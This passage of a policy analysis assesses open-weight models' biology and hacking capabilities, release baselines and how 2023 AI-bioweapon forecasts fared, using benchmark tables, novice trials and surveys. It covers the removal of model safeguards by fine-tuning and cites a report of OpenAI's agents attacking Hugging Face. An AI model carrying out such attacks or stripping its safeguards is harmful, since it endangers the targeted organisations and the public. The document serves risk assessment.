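The backward calculation assumes that developers noticed promptly when a closed model reached the dangerous level. If open models trailed closed ones by 3 months, an open model could have reached that level in 2024 only if Anthropic noticed about 8 months late. With a 12-month lag, Anthropic would have had to notice about 17 months late. An 8-month delay is possible, since the tests were weak and the thresholds vague. OpenAI's o1 came out five months before Opus 4 and scored almost the same on the index. But even if o1 was the first closed model at the dangerous level, open models with a 3-month lag would have reached it in March 2025.

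The lag may also have been unusually short at that time. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. R1 came out about a month after the full version of o1 and scored only 3 points lower. With a one-month lag, an open model could have matched the level before 2025 only if a closed model had reached it by the end of November 2024. Closed models then included o1-preview, which was stronger than V3 but still 7 points below Opus 4. Even with the shorter lag, the dates therefore fall after the end of 2024, though not by much.

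Errors in the opposite direction are just as likely. Anthropic's decision was a precaution, so Opus 4 may have been below the level where it would give novices serious help. In that case, both closed and open models reached that level later.

A weaker assumption is that the lag in biology equals the lag in general ability. o3 scores higher than Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index, yet OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold for biology a month before Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its own threshold. The two companies' thresholds differ, but the mismatch still shows that a general score is a poor guide to when models reached a given level in biology. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. The lag in biology could be shorter, because open models do relatively well on science questions. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA but solved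 32% of CAISI's hacking puzzles, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. The lag could be longer if a developer removes hazardous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

All the estimates use open models' release dates and are based on tests of the models more or less as released. A skilled group could have improved V3 before DeepSeek did, so some people might have had R1's abilities a little before January 2025. R1 scored 3.5 points below Opus 4, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The calculation supports a fairly confident "no" on general ability for the ordinary V3, but only a probable "no" for the best model that anyone could have made from V3's weights.

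### Hacking tests of the 2026 models

The forward calculation is easiest to check in cybersecurity, where governments have tested several open models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty on AISI's 70 short exercises. GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

GLM-5.2 was weaker at sustained attacks. AISI's 32-step exercise simulates a company network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so progress on them overstates what a model could do against a well-protected company. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

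Kimi K3 came next. Moonshot released it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it jointly for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. According to The Decoder, neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 built a complete exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20.

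Even so, the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself once given access to a network. In Meta's autonomous tests two years earlier, Llama 3.1 405B had failed every time it tried to exploit a weakness.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Claude Mythos Preview had also built exploits from Firefox patches. The two tests differed, so the result does not prove that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview. But an open model could do similar work about six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

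### Biology tests of the 2026 models

Public assessments of open models in biology are much more limited. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did. CAISI scored whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were accurate. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro tested the model on science in general.

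The widest comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection AI published in November with its first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection ran several of SecureBio's tests on Beam and 12 other open models, three times each. To get a point, a model had to select every correct statement and no wrong ones. The exception was World-Class Biology, where the model wrote its own answers and other language models marked them.

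| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52.0% | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |

DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 52% on the virology questions, about two and a half times the experts' average. The 107 questions come from an updated Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out the 172 that need images. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, though they clearly outscored the experts. On the human pathogens test, all 13 models, including gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, beat the expert reference.

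By 2026, several open models could answer difficult written questions about laboratory work better than specialists. Active Site's laboratory trial showed that this is weak evidence of practical help, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into changes in real risk.

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and they had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Experts helped design a scoring guide with 14 weighted criteria.

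| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices. The trial cannot support this conclusion because it had no group working without a model. The 2023 Llama 2 exercise, which concerned the same virus, also lacked such a group.

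The low scores suggest that most untrained people get little from these models in an afternoon. They are weaker evidence about how common the exceptions are, because one high score among ten people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to about 45%. Even a rate of a few per cent would matter if many people tried.

Refusals may also explain part of Beam's lower average. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, but Reflection's account of the trial does not mention doing this for either model.

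### Beam's case for release

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", the same rating it gave for chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Under its safety framework, "Limited" means the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

The evidence supports most of that claim. Beam ranked eighth of 13 models on two of the four knowledge tests and eleventh on both tasks in which models used software tools to work on DNA sequences. It came first on human pathogens, but only one point separated the top five models. Someone who wanted help from an open model already had alternatives at least as good.

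The argument about access, however, leaves out cost. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computation to run than many comparable models. That helps honest customers, but it also makes misuse cheaper, especially hacking, where an attacker can gain a lot from repeated attempts. A model can therefore add to the risk without being more capable than its rivals. How much it adds would depend on whether cost was holding anyone back. AISI's figures suggest that it often was not, since a long attack run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $1.19.

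### The rising baseline

A "Limited" rating compares Beam with models already available, so the rating would be the same whether those models were harmless or very dangerous. The next developer can then add Beam to the models used for comparison and apply the same test.

The scores in Epoch AI's index show how far this can go. Suppose a regulator had approved any open model that scored no more than 8 points above the best one already available. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, the open models in the table would have added these amounts:

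| New open model | Points above the previous one | Points above Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 3.6 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.7 | 17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 19.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.4 | 22.6 |

The regulator would have approved every release, and no single decision would have seemed important. Over 21 months, open models would still have gone from well below Opus 4 to 8 points above it. These scores measure general ability, not how dangerous the models are.

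The test is even weaker if the baseline includes closed models, as NTIA's did in 2024. Open models usually lag closed ones by several months, so a closed model with the same capabilities almost always exists already. An open release would therefore almost never fail the test, unless the assessor considered the closed model's safeguards.

A developer also cannot assume that someone has properly assessed the models in its baseline. Beam's rating relies on comparisons with models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The British and American institutes' joint assessment of K3 concentrated on hacking, and CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not measure accuracy. If nobody has established how dangerous those models are, finding that Beam is no worse does not show how dangerous Beam is.

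There is still a good case for using the rising baseline to decide whether to release a particular model. If Beam had been withheld, people would still have had Kimi K3, but honest users would have lost a model they could run privately and study. AISI counts some safety research among the benefits of open weights. Defenders also use these models. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Beam also refused dangerous biology requests more often than all but one of the other models, so ordinary users who switched to it would have had a model with better safeguards.

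A fixed baseline would make Reflection responsible for risks that other companies had already created. It would also penalise cautious developers most, since those who ignored the standard would go on releasing models. This is a serious objection to judging individual companies by a fixed baseline alone, particularly when the leading open models come from several countries.

The argument is weaker for whoever releases the most capable open model, because that release raises the baseline. It is also weaker when several companies are about to reach a new capability level at the same time. Each can say that its own release will make no difference because the others will publish anyway. If they all reason this way, the new level becomes available to everyone and no company accepts responsibility.

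OpenAI and Anthropic avoid part of the problem by keeping their baselines fixed at 2021 and 2023. Reflection could have added a fixed baseline to its comparison with Kimi K3 by including a group that had only internet access. With ten people in each group, however, the study would have detected only a very large effect.

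## How the 2023 forecasts of AI-assisted bioweapons fared

In July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026, so his forecast and a few others from 2023 can now be compared with what happened. Language models could answer expert questions in biology sooner than most specialists expected, but nobody has shown that they made untrained people capable of an attack.

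### Amodei's wording

Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether language models could help someone misuse biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei wrote that some steps in misusing biology required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. He said the models of 2023 could "fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated the trend two to three years ahead and saw a "substantial risk" that AI systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless suitable guardrails were in place, which could give a much wider range of actors the technical ability to mount a large-scale attack.

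Amodei was forecasting what people would be able to do. He did not predict an attack, and he gave no probability.

He called the extrapolation "straightforward", but his own figures leave a lot of room. He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing 2 to 5 times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was roughly doubling every year:

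low estimate: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year
high estimate: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

The increase would be 32-fold after two years at the low rate and 8,000-fold after three years at the high rate. Amodei did not explain how large an increase would let models supply the missing steps, so the dates came more from Anthropic's judgement than from this arithmetic.

Other versions of the forecast left out its qualifications. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken version about AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", with no condition about guardrails. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that he feared this could happen "in as little as two years". A reader who knew only the newspaper's version might have judged the forecast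 wrong in July 2025, a year too early.

### Other statements from 2023

Anthropic gave the same dates in a blog post, which *Propaganda or Science* quotes at length. Experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information from Anthropic's models. The company thought the models' advantage over the internet was probably small but growing fast, and worried that the risks might be "actualized in the next two to three years, rather than five or more". 1a3orn objected that Anthropic had published this conclusion without the data, so outsiders could not tell what "small" meant or whether the experts had spent as long searching the internet as questioning the models.

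Amodei also pointed the senators to March 2023 testimony in which Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, raised similar concerns. Most of the other warnings described earlier gave no date for when the danger would arrive.

| Who | What they expected | Date given | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Models able to supply every missing step | July 2025 to July 2026 | In part |
| Anthropic's blog post | Risks "actualized" | 2025 to 2026 | Barely, since this could mean either an ability or an attack |
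| Soice and colleagues | Pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists identify them | None | No |
| Gopal and colleagues | Future open models that do more harm than good | None | No |
| Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper | Extreme biological risk, perhaps "soon" | None | No |
| Kaufman | Probably no Llama model at GPT-4's level in 2024 | End of 2024 | Yes, and Meta released one in July 2024 |

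The sceptics' views are even harder to score. 1a3orn accepted that Anthropic's statements were "more than zero evidence" about future open models, and described what better evidence would look like. That is a standard for judging evidence, so events in 2026 cannot prove it right or wrong. One of the Llama 2 study's authors offered sceptics a bet that would have set a date, but both sides would first have had to agree on how small an effect on biological research counted as almost none.

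### Scoring the parts separately

Amodei's forecast and the wider worry about open models include several claims, and some have done much better than others.

| Claim | July 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have the knowledge | Largely true on written tests, but plans still had critical errors | The same, with fewer errors | No clear change |
| Novices gain real ability | At most a modest gain in the laboratory | Unsettled | Unsettled |
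| Open release spreads the ability | Just beginning | True of written knowledge | True of written knowledge |
| Someone carries out an attack | None known | None known | None known |

The claim about knowledge was the most accurate. By the start of the period Amodei's forecast covered, leading models were outscoring most virologists on written troubleshooting questions. But he had written of models filling in "all" the missing pieces, and they had not supplied everything a novice needed. Everyone in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial made at least one critical error, and people who used Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 still averaged 4.3 critical errors, though some of these errors may have been the participants' own.

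The best evidence on novices is Active Site's laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The models it used were more than a year old when the period Amodei's forecast covered ended, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Amodei also wrote about a wider range of "actors", who need not be novices. The people in the five cases that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 and 2026 were apparently trained researchers, and trials of novices cannot show how much a model helps them.

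Amodei warned that bad actors could "repurpose open-source models if powerful enough open-source models become available". He gave no separate date, but one can be estimated from the lag between closed and open models. A lag of 3 to 12 months would mean open models reached the level he described between October 2025 and July 2027. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate, cited by Özcan and colleagues, put the lag longer, at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, which would give December 2025 to May 2028. On either estimate, his forecast did not imply that an open model would be dangerous before 2025.

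His condition about guardrails matters less for open-weight models because users can remove them. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to have no safeguards. The best protections against such changes withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of further training. Developers of closed models did add guardrails in 2025, so a lack of misuse could mean either that the models were too weak or that the guardrails worked. Trials with the filters turned off avoid this ambiguity.

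A forecast of "substantial risk" is hard to grade even when the facts are clear, because it gives no probability. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| What "substantial risk" might have meant | Score if the claim came true | Score if it did not |
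|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Amodei's words could reasonably mean that he privately put the probability of his claim about missing pieces at 20% or at 60%. If the claim turned out to be false, an estimate of 20% was very good and one of 60% was worse than a coin toss.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how various abilities of language models would change that chance.

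| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

Most survey participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Language models had probably also reached a second capability level described in the survey, which was giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

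The experts' answers are somewhat inconsistent. They estimated a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a written test than if it enabled half of all untrained people to make a live virus, although the second would be far more alarming. The gap is small and may be noise. The experts may also have treated early success on the test as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general.

The safeguards in the last row combined screening of customers and orders by companies that make DNA, protections against jailbreaks, and a requirement that frontier models be closed. An open-weight model of the same ability would remove much of that protection, though the screening would still help.

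If the survey's estimates were right, o3's result should have raised the risk about fivefold. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group of 77 people later in 2025, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two surveys are not exactly comparable, since the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but nothing suggests that forecasters thought the risk had risen fivefold. They also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

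Forecasters overestimated how well novices with language models would do in the laboratory. The median participant in the later survey expected 27% of them to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. After learning this, 26 participants lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The experts in the first survey had made the opposite mistake about a test, expecting success more than five years later than it came. Early success on a benchmark is therefore a poor reason to move forecasts of real danger forward by the same number of years.

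### Why the lack of an attack says little

No one is known to have carried out a major biological attack with help from AI. This does not show that the models cannot provide much help, because large biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one are likely in any case.

Two years without a large epidemic are weak evidence about whether language models have raised the risk. On the experts' figures, the chance of two such years is 99.4% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 97.0% if language models have raised it to 1.5%. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the risk had risen fivefold at 49.4%. It would take about 57 years without a large epidemic to halve the odds of that increase.

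The number of attempts matters most. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into six factors, starting with how many people have both the intent and the resources. Later factors include technical and operational success and whether an attack grows into an epidemic. A language model might greatly improve the chance of technical success and still leave no visible trace if hardly anyone tries. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and attempts are independent:

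chance of no successful attack in *n* attempts = (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose that, without a model, 2% of attempts succeed, and that a model raises this to 6%.

| Attempts | No success without the model | No success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 92% | 78% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.2% |

A lack of attacks would be strong evidence against the model's usefulness after 100 attempts, weak evidence after four, and no evidence if nobody had tried. Phishing is closer to the 100-attempt case because criminals try it constantly.

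Terrorist groups have usually preferred cheap and reliable weapons, which helps explain why so few attempt biological attacks. But former members of Boko Haram interviewed by Juelich (2026) for *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* said they had started using AI years earlier. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for bombings and other attacks. So people who want to cause harm do use these tools, but mostly for things other than biology.

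Failed attempts are also hard to detect. Anthropic found its five cases because it could monitor its own customers, but nobody can monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses the "Lucretius problem", the related mistake of inferring future risks only from past experience. The years without an AI-assisted biological attack are evidence against extreme claims. If Llama 2 had made it easy for any user to produce a pandemic virus, some of its many users would probably have done so by now. But the absence of attacks cannot distinguish a model that gives no help from one that triples a rare attacker's chance of success.

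### Were the warnings premature?

One view, which has some merit, is that people lost credibility by raising the alarm over models that turned out to be harmless. Soice and colleagues drew a sweeping conclusion from a one-hour classroom exercise, and Gopal and colleagues used Llama 2 to illustrate a danger they expected from later models. A policymaker who saw either demonstration could easily have thought the danger had already arrived and, when it did not materialise, may have found the next warning harder to believe.

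Lawson (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, arguing that dramatic warnings about technology distracted the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are now making the same mistake with AI. But one of Lawson's examples is an August 2026 report in which the House Intelligence Committee warned about "Black Swan" risks from AI, so the early warnings had not destroyed the credibility of later ones with that committee. Lawson's complaint is that officials believe such warnings too readily.

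The other view is that the forecasts named 2025 or 2026, so the harmless models of 2023 and 2024 do not refute them. This is correct for Amodei's testimony. He described the models of 2023 as unreliable, and when he discussed DeepSeek in February 2025, he still put the danger in the future. A person can also consistently believe that Llama 2 was safe and that governments needed rules before a more dangerous model came out, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are released.

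Since July 2026, however, supporters of the forecast can no longer answer doubts about novices by saying that its date has not arrived. *AI and Biological Risk*, a later online post, gave late 2025 as its median date for AI that could support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. That date has also passed, but both the post's forecast and Amodei's claim about novices remain unsettled.

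The second view is therefore the better account of Amodei's forecast, and the first is a fair criticism of how some researchers presented the evidence. Neither view supports the claim that Llama-class models were dangerous when Meta released them.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

A more careful forecast would define the event in advance. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, is an attempt to do this. A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine a failure and work out what caused it. The paper contains two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attack might occur.

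Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that an attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These limits come from definitions in some laws on frontier AI. This definition makes it much easier to agree on whether the event has happened than Anthropic's word "actualized" does. But it leaves out smaller attacks that could reveal a lot about what models can do. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, so a similar AI-assisted attack might count only if the damage was large enough.

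Casper expects that the first major attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. The prediction would be false if, for example, the attacker used a closed model with strong safeguards. But people will judge those safeguards after an attack has succeeded, when almost any safeguards will look poor. The prediction would be stronger if it included, before any attack, a list of the closed models considered well safeguarded.

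Predictions about how an attack will happen also remain untested until one does. A single attack would then settle all of them at once, which would be little evidence of anyone's forecasting skill. Forecasts of trial results avoid this problem because another trial could test them. After the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues surveyed people about how often novices with language models would succeed if it were repeated. The median forecast was 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.
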